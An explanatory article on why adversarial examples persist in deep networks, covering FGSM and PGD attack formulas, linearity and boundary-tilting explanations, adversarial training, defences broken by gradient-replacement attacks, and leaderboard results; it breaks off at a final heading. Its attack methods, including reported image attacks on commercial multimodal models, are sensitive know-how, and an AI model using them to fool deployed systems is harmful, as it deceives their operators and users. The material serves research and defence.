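# Why adversarial examples persist, and what the interpretability of deep networks has to do with it

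## What adversarial examples are and how interpretability enters

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to turn a machine-learning model's correct answer into a wrong one. Researchers described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and no defence since has removed it. Large commercial models that accept both images and text are also vulnerable. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. The alteration can also be physical. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), scratch patterns on a camera's cover, optimised against a depth-estimation model, shifted the distances that the model reported.

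A common explanation for why adversarial examples persist is that nobody understands what a deep network computes. Engineers choose a network's general form and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and nothing indicates what each number does. Interpretability is the field that tries to describe these computations in terms people can understand. The supposed link between the two problems is plausible but vague, and it covers several different claims.

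### Classifiers, gradients and perturbation budgets

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed set. For an image, x is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A deep neural network computes f in stages called layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of numbers from earlier layers and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in that list is a unit, or neuron. A layer with 500 units turns every input into a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units. The last layer produces one score per label (the logits). The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the classifier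 returns the most probable label.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. Cross-entropy, a standard choice, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. The attacker then uses this gradient to change the pixels so that the loss rises. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), does this in repeated small steps.

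An adversarial change must be small, so researchers fix a perturbation budget, ε, and a norm for measuring the change. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, the L∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|, and the L2 norm is the straight-line length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these are scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. An L2 budget of 1 allows one value to change from darkest to brightest, or all of them to change by about two thirds of a step.

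Let x be an input with correct label y that f classifies correctly. An adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, while the correct label of x′ is still y. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks the wrong label in advance. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give essentially this definition, and their experiments show that the condition that the correct label stays the same can't always be checked directly. In an artificial task with a known rule for the right answer, they could recompute the correct label after every attack and confirm that it had not changed. Photographs have no such rule, so they followed the usual practice of assuming that a change within the budget ε leaves the original label correct, instead of having a person judge each altered image.

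Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst possible attack within the budget. Nobody can compute that attack exactly for a large network, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) points out that existing attacks only approximate it. A measured figure is thus an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack may make the model misclassify inputs that it classified correctly under earlier ones.

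### The 2013 paper and its two findings

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Battista Biggio and colleagues were developing similar gradient-based attacks at about the same time. *Intriguing properties* opens with a result about interpretability, though people remember it for the attack. Its experiments covered small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier; and QuocNet, a network of about a billion parameters trained without labels on some ten million images from YouTube.

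Researchers at the time interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most strongly and looking for a shared theme. Szegedy and colleagues did this with images the network had not trained on, then repeated it with random directions in activation space in place of single units. The themes were just as clear. In AlexNet, one unit picked out white flowers and another picked out round green or yellow objects, while one random direction picked out white dogs and another picked out dogs with brown heads. They concluded that the space of activations as a whole, rather than the individual units, holds most of the meaning.

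The evidence for this was visual inspection. The statistician Cosma Shalizi soon objected, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* (2014), that people are very good at finding themes in random collections; in one psychological study, they found a common thread in random lists of words. A fair test would measure how much meaning people see in a random handful of training images, but the original paper did not include that comparison. Later measurements also weigh against the strong form of the claim. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites work in which unit directions matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) compared the activity of units with labelled visual concepts and found single units that matched "tree" in networks that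 had never received that label. So units do seem somewhat special. The weaker idea, that a network can encode a property as a direction spread over many units, has lasted, and much current interpretability research starts from it.

The other finding in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" concerned stability. Most vision researchers assumed that a classifier which generalises well to new photographs would also correctly classify slightly altered copies of them, because a tiny change to an image does not change what it depicts. The paper tested this by looking for the smallest perturbation r to an image x, measured in the L2 norm, that makes the classifier f assign x + r a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, the paper approximated it with a standard optimisation routine (L-BFGS), which minimised the size of r multiplied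 by a constant c, plus the loss for the wrong label. It then searched over c for a solution that produced the wrong label.

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every sample they tried, in every network. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two brightness steps out of 255. AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich" in the paper's display of randomly chosen images. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0% on the network they were computed for. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, left the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. So a perturbation's direction matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets"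 that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.

Simple linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, failed in the same way. Attacks succeeded even against one trained with extreme regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Of the models tested on MNIST, one built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input) was the most resistant, though not immune.

The authors were most surprised that a fairly large fraction of the altered digits also misled networks with different numbers of layers or different starting weights. The same held when they split the MNIST training data into two halves of 30,000 images and trained one network on each. This should not happen if adversarial examples were an accident of one training run, or a sign that a network had memorised its particular data. The detailed measurements came only from small non-convolutional networks trained on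 digits, but later work has confirmed the result many times.

The paper contains no experiment that connects its two findings. It attributes both, in general terms, to the fact that training finds very flexible computations automatically, with no pressure to make them intuitive. It also offers a more specific connection, which is that looking at the natural images that excite a unit shows how the network behaves on those images but not on any others, including the nearly identical images on which the attacks succeed.

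### What an explanation has to account for

Research since 2013 has established a small set of facts that can be used to test any proposed cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) collects several of them, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compiled an overlapping list in 2020.

For almost any input that a standard network classifies correctly, someone with access to the network can create an adversarial example by finding a small perturbation that changes the answer. Simple gradient methods are usually enough. Large, generally capable models are also vulnerable. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports successful attacks on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

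When magnified enough to be visible, the perturbations usually look like fine-grained static, with nothing in them that a person would associate with the new label. But in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, the magnified perturbations show outlines of the target object, so perturbations need not be meaningless to people.

Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one model often works on another that the attacker has never inspected. This is how researchers attack commercial systems whose weights are secret. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also note that a single fixed perturbation can mislead a network on most of the images it is added to. Different images and networks therefore share much of the weakness, whatever it is.

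Adversarial training, which trains a model on new attacked inputs generated as it learns, is among the most effective defences, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate that it takes up to fifty times as much computation as ordinary training. It also typically lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robustness to perturbations measured in one norm may not extend to those measured in another.

Networks that have undergone adversarial training appear easier to interpret, which is odd because nobody designed the training to have this effect. Gorton and Lewis cite evidence that the neurons in these networks correspond more closely to concepts that people recognise. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues are more guarded and write that the internal representations of robust models are "seemingly closer to our human intuitions".

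### Two kinds of interpretability

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises a system's computations in terms humans can understand. This definition covers two rather different activities.

One kind of interpretability method explains single outputs. It typically produces a saliency map, an image that shows how strongly each input pixel influences the model's answer. In the simplest version, the map is the gradient of the chosen label's score with respect to the input, which is nearly the same calculation an attacker starts from. Each map applies to one image and one answer, and the gradient describes the model only for very small changes to that image. Räuker and colleagues warn that gradient-based explanations are no more valid than this local approximation.

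Mechanistic interpretability has the larger aim of identifying the internal features and computations that produce a network's behaviour across many inputs. Researchers look for the inputs that activate a neuron, synthesise new ones that activate it more strongly, switch neurons off to see what the network can no longer do, or trace small subnetworks that carry out a recognisable task. This work is often hindered because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons.

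When a model calls the panda a dog, a saliency map is meant to show which pixels mattered. A mechanistic account would have to identify the internal features that the altered pixels activated and trace how those features led to "dog".

### Three readings of the link

The claim that adversarial examples persist because networks are unreadable can mean at least three things.

On the common-cause reading, one property of networks makes them both hard to read and easy to fool. Superposition is the leading candidate. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it may be a major contributor to adversarial examples or even the primary cause, while Stevinson and colleagues argue more modestly that it is sufficient to create the vulnerability but not necessary. On this view, unreadability is another effect of the shared property, not a cause of the vulnerability. The natural test is to change that property and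 see whether readability and robustness change together.

The missing-diagnosis reading holds that the weakness cannot be repaired until somebody understands it, whatever its origin. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) says that without knowing a model's weaknesses, "we cannot fix its potential problems". *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) argues that because current models are black boxes, it is harder to understand why adversarial examples exist and to tell whether an attack has taken place. Stevinson and colleagues make the milder claim that an account of the internal representations could inform more principled defences. A defence that worked without anyone knowing why would refute the strict form of this reading. If a full explanation of the weakness led to no fix, the reading could still be true but would be much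 less useful.

The joint-remedy reading holds that making networks robust makes them readable, and that making them readable makes them robust. Räuker and colleagues list both directions among the connections between the two fields, citing for the second work that improves robustness by penalising large input gradients during training. Either claim could be true without the other, and neither requires knowing what causes adversarial examples. Both depend on what "readable" means, because a training method might produce cleaner saliency maps without producing neurons that each have a single meaning, or the reverse.

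## How attacks are computed, and the explanation from linearity

The attack in the 2013 paper solved a separate optimisation problem for every image, which was slow. Later attacks use the input gradient more directly. In 2014, the success of the simplest one led to the first detailed explanation of why adversarial examples exist.

### From a gradient to an attack

An attacker with a copy of the network runs an image x through it and computes the loss L(x, y), where y is the correct label. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives the input gradient, ∇ₓL. Its entry for each pixel value is positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. The attacker moves each pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, then reduces any change that exceeds the budget.

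Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function turns each positive number into +1 and each negative number into −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε, however small its gradient. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of δᵢ × gᵢ, where δᵢ is the change to pixel value i and gᵢ is its gradient. If no change may exceed ε in size, each term is largest when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). With three pixels, gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and ε = 0.03, the attacker adds 0.03, −0.03 and 0.03, and the predicted rise in loss is 0.03 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.024. Under an L2 budget, the best single step is the gradient scaled to length ε. In a targeted attack, the attacker moves the input in the direction that lowers the loss for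 the chosen wrong label.

The gradient is only accurate close to the point where the attacker computed it. PGD therefore takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original value. If a pixel has brightness 100 out of 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, four upward steps bring the pixel to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient for that pixel later changes sign, the pixel moves back down, which can't happen in a one-step attack.

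Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard. For each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points within the budget. The end points lay far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but their losses were almost the same. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Repeated steps made the attack stronger. A CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

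Attackers can use gradients against any model trained with them. Backpropagation computes the gradients for the weights by working backwards from the loss through every layer. The first layer multiplies its weights by the pixel values, so continuing the calculation one stage further gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. This takes about as much computation as one training step on one image. Some developers have tried to hide this gradient from attackers, but that defence failed.

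However, a usable gradient doesn't explain why such small changes to the image succeed. A network could have a usable gradient everywhere and still change its answer only when the image is changed a lot.

### The linearity explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that the cause was extreme non-linearity. The linearity argument starts with a single weighted sum, w · x, where x is an image with n pixels and w contains one weight per pixel. Adding a perturbation η to x changes the sum by w · η. If η = ε · sign(w), every term in w · η is positive and the total change is εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the output grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

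A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, the aligned perturbation shifts the output by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the signs are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only 0.031 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The ratio is √3,072, about 55, when all the weights have the same size, and somewhat smaller when they vary. If the output is the score of a logistic regression, which converts scores into probabilities, an image with a score of 0.85 has a 70% probability of belonging to its class. The aligned perturbation lowers this to 47% and changes the predicted class, while the random one barely changes the probability. Szegedy and colleagues had observed the same contrast between adversarial changes and much larger random noise.

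Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers keep deep networks close to linear because such networks are easier to train. For example, a unit that replaces negative values with zero is exactly linear whenever its input is positive. If networks are this linear, a single step along the sign of the gradient should fool them, and it usually did. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a classifier without hidden layers to 99.9%. A deeper "maxout" network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network reached an error rate of 87.15%. The change to each MNIST pixel is large, up to a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read the digits.

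Goodfellow and colleagues also altered a single digit steadily along the attack direction and plotted the network's ten scores. The scores changed along nearly straight lines, and the network gave wrong answers across a wide, unbroken stretch. This fits poorly with the earlier view that adversarial examples lie in tiny scattered pockets. It also suggests why perturbations transfer between models. An attack needs only a direction roughly aligned with the gradient, and models trained on the same task may learn similar weights. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network did so 54.3% of the time. An RBF network is much less linear and responds only to inputs near stored templates. It misclassified 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence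 in those mistakes was 1.2%.

### A readable classifier that still fails

In one of these experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues used an easily interpreted model, a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It has one weight for each of the 784 pixels plus a constant b, so anyone can print the weights as a picture and check any decision by hand. The model misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary test digits and 99% of the test digits after FGSM perturbed them with ε = 0.25.

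For this model, FGSM is exactly the worst attack the L∞ budget allows. If y is +1 for one digit and −1 for the other, the model is correct when the margin y(w · x + b) is positive, and the attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An image is therefore safe from every perturbation within the budget if its margin is larger than this reduction. Unlike a measured robust accuracy, this is a guarantee for each image, and it needs no search for attacks.

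So a model can be completely readable and still almost completely vulnerable, which rules out the simplest version of the claim that networks are easy to fool because nobody can read them. It is weaker evidence against the missing-diagnosis reading, which says only that understanding is necessary for a repair. Understanding the linear model shows what a repair would require. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a linear model can't hold its output constant around each training image while giving different images different outputs, so a robust classifier would need at least one hidden layer.

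"Readable" could also mean that the weights correspond to something a person would recognise, and researchers looking at the same picture disagree about whether they do. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a person would not readily connect the perturbation with the difference between 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that the weights look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. If they are right, adversarial examples fool the classifier even though it is readable in this stronger sense too.

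### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin mainly criticized the argument from dimension. The perturbation's effect, w · η, grows with the number of pixels, but so does the ordinary score, w · x, and only their ratio matters. In the worked example, a shift of 0.96 is serious if scores are usually around 1 and trivial if they are usually around 50.

To test this, they enlarged the MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier on each version to separate 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Both misclassified 99% of the digits after an average change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images had more than fifty times as many pixels. The test shows that a higher pixel count alone doesn't make a classifier more fragile, but it doesn't cover every way dimension could matter, because interpolated pixels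 add little new information.

They also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. The images it classified had 10,000 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right half, depending on the class. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. Following its gradient from a black image turns the right half grey and then white, which changes the image's true class. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

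Their alternative starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values. Imagine two groups of points on a sheet of paper, separated by a flat board that cuts through the sheet. The board separates the points equally well whether it stands upright or leans, as long as it crosses the paper along the same line. But when it leans until it almost lies on the paper, every point is close to it in a direction off the page. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. The directions off the page represent directions in which the data hardly vary, so the training examples do little to determine the tilt.

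For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin measure tilt as the angle δ between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. If the boundary passes midway between those averages, its distance from each is proportional to cos δ. In one of their examples, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary towards the low-variance direction, from 9 to 81 degrees, changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. If the averages do not differ in that direction, their distance from the boundary falls by a factor of about six.

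Overfitting can cause this tilt. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers on 3s and 7s at seven strengths of regularisation. At the strongest, the angle was about 4 degrees and the weights resembled the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. At the weakest, the angle was about 83 degrees, the weights looked like static, and errors on new digits increased. In an extreme case, they first rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction, a common preparation step. The resulting classifier had an error rate of only 1.5%, but changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to change its answers.

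This explains why some linear classifiers fail under imperceptible static while others fail only under visible smudges, which the linearity argument does not. It is less clear whether this applies to deep networks. Tanay and Griffin experimented only with linear classifiers and offered the extension as a hypothesis. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. Overfitting is also hard to reconcile with the 2013 finding that perturbations transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

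### How linear deep networks are

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A network whose units replace negative values with zero is made of many linear pieces, and they found a way to list every piece along a line between two images. If the strictest version of the linearity explanation were right, an image and its FGSM counterpart would lie on the same piece. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the line between the two crossed many pieces, more than a line in a random direction did. The gradient along the line differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. They concluded that the explanation's basic assumption was false.

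*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the linear prediction holds in seven image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. It compared each encoder's actual response with the one its gradients predicted. Along random directions, the typical prediction was off by more than 10% once the average pixel change reached between 0.05 and 0.31 of a brightness step, depending on the encoder. A budget of 8/255 allows eight steps. The prediction failed even sooner along the most sensitive direction, where the typical response at about one brightness step was less than a fifth of its predicted size.

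The gradient is still useful well beyond that distance. Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested a method that changes an image by about a third of a brightness step to raise a classifier's confidence. The confidence moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount. They also examined DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear, steps to where the nearest class boundary should be, and repeats if the label hasn't changed. On a linear classifier the first step would always succeed. On four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it succeeded for between 8.5% and 39.4% of images. A deep network is therefore linear enough for the gradient to give a good direction, but not for the formula εmn to predict the size of the effect. Mądry and colleagues found that even the direction becomes less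 reliable as the allowed perturbation grows, and that some successful perturbations pointed partly against the original gradient.

Measurements mostly suggest that robust networks are more linear than ordinary ones, whereas they should be less linear if networks fail because they are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer linear pieces in robustly trained networks. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that adversarial training barely changed the distance over which the linear prediction holds, at 0.20 to 0.23 of a brightness step, but made the predicted response about forty times smaller at the largest training budget. So robust networks seem to have gentler slopes, and the slope determines how far a small change can move the output.

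The linear account predicts that adversarial examples occupy broad regions, and this part of it has held up well. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest input that the network misclassified, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and for ordinarily trained networks the perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. The decision boundary usually stayed close to the image between these directions too, which is evidence against adversarial examples lying in isolated pockets.

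### Universal perturbations and the unexplained directions

In a linear classifier with two classes, one perturbation works on every image of a class, because the gradient points along the same line everywhere. Deep networks approximately share this property. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single small pattern v that changes a network's label for most images when added to them. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time, skipping any whose label the current v already changes. For each of the others, it finds the smallest extra change that would change the label, adds it to v, and projects v back within the size limit.

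With a budget of 10 brightness steps, patterns computed from 10,000 training images changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. The pattern computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced this to a shared structure in one of the networks, CaffeNet. For many images, they computed the shortest perturbation that crossed the decision boundary, and these perturbations lay mostly within a small set of directions. A random pattern drawn from the 100 most important of these directions changed the labels of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an equally large pattern drawn from the whole space. The sensitive directions therefore depend largely on the network and its task rather than on the individual image.

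Once the weights are known, the formula ε · sign(w) gives the best attack, but linearity doesn't explain why training produces those weights, or why separately trained networks are sensitive to similar directions that mean nothing to people. This is the main gap in the explanation. Boundary tilting adds that the data constrain some directions only weakly, but it doesn't identify which of them a deep network will come to depend on. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still describes the origins of adversarial attacks as "mysterious". Some proposed answers appeal to concentration of measure, a general property of high-dimensional spaces, and others to real patterns in the data that people don't use. Gorton and Lewis instead point to interference inside the network between features that share the same dimensions.

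## Why defences have reduced the problem but not removed it

Adversarial training has outlasted most other defences, and it does not depend on a theory of why adversarial examples exist. It has raised robust accuracy a great deal since 2017, but the best network on the standard CIFAR-10 test still misclassifies about a quarter of the images when they are attacked.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

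Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x with correct labels y. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most damaging perturbation δ that the budget allows. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for weights that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss were close to zero for every image, no perturbation within the budget would succeed, however the attacker found it.

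The training loop uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum. For each batch, it starts from a random point within the budget around each training image and runs PGD against the current weights. It then computes the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels, and updates the weights once. Because the update changes the network, the loop computes new attacks the next time it reaches the same images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of two brightness levels each, with a budget of eight.

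The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, so it isn't obvious that training against it should work. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Deep networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

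How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used in training and the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the one-step attack, FGSM, with a large budget, the networks overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Size matters because a robust decision boundary has to keep a whole box of images around each original on the correct side, which takes a more complicated shape than separating the originals alone. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training could make them accurate.

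On MNIST, the robust network, trained with a budget of ε = 0.3, classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, 93.2% after 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% after an attack with 100 steps and 20 random starts. An ordinary network of the same design fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone. However, the robust network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed the training budget. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was only 45.8%, but Mądry and colleagues still hoped that robust networks were within reach.

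The main practical obstacle was the amount of computation, since every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as training an ordinary one. This gave researchers a strong reason to look for defences that needed less computation.

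### Defences that hid the gradient

A defence can withstand PGD without making the network robust if it leaves PGD without a useful gradient. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the network. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, but PGD can't find them.

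*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three ways in which defences hide the gradient and developed an attack for each. Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the image through the real defence to get the output, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step barely changes the image, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work over many iterations.

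Other defences transform the image at random, which makes any single gradient unreliable. The attacker responds by averaging the gradients over many random transformations. A third group first runs a long repeated computation on the image, which makes the gradient shrink to nothing or explode. The attacker can search only among images that the computation leaves unchanged, and so does not need to calculate a gradient through it.

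Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, all presented as resistant to attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on hiding gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, although some of those figures exclude adversarial training that was part of the original defences. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy. The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% against perturbations half as large.

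Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of hidden gradients. One is that an attack with a single step does better than an attack with many. Another is that an attacker who can't inspect the network does better than one who can. A third is that some attacks fail even with no limit on the perturbation, when the attacker could replace the image entirely. If a defence shows any of these signs, its measured robustness probably reflects a weak attack.

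Researchers then began to design "adaptive" attacks for each new defence, but a defender has to rule out every attack, and these tests could miss one that worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though their developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

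These failures give some support to the missing-diagnosis reading, although that reading usually describes a different kind of ignorance. The developers misunderstood why their defences passed the tests. Athalye and colleagues could find the error by studying how gradients flowed through each defence, without needing to know what the network's internal features meant.

### Standard tests and the record on CIFAR-10

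A common minimum test makes results comparable, although no fixed attack can replace an adaptive one. AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions, and a third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding them.

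RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and lowers a score when a stronger attack becomes known. In April 2026 it listed 98 defended models for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. An ordinary network on the same list classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. The table lists the record-setting entries by year of publication.

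| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | none |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | yes |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | yes |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | yes |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic |

The 2018 entry is Mądry and colleagues' method, and the 2024 entry was still in first place in April 2026. Robust accuracy rose by about 15 points in the first year of this record and by about 14 points over the next five years.

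Hidden gradients still inflate some scores. The 2024 record holder, with a method called MeanSparse added, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack using the gradient replacement of Athalye and colleagues cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the model's score without MeanSparse. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers used perturbations computed on the network it was built from. Four published defences at the bottom of the list have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%.

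Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models average 93.65% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. Part of that gap comes from the choice of architecture. On ImageNet, where all 30 robust models were matched to ordinary ones with the same or nearly the same architecture, the average loss was 8.5 points. Better training has narrowed the gap, but theoretical work suggests that some of it is unavoidable.

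ImageNet tests usually use a budget of 4/255, half that used for CIFAR-10. The highest ImageNet leaderboard score that Bunzel reports, as of July 2026, is 62.12%. That model uses MeanSparse and was tested with AutoAttack, so an adaptive attack might lower its score. Wang and colleagues had already reported a higher score, 71.0% under AutoAttack, in 2024. They trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web. The largest earlier robust networks had about 200 million weights.

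To keep the computation manageable, Wang and colleagues trained mostly on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In tests on a smaller network, halving the height and width of the images during the main phase cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only two points. Scale also gave the billion-weight network some protection against kinds of attack not used in its training. Although it was trained only against L∞ attacks, it beat earlier L∞-trained models by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes.

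### Why robust training needs more data

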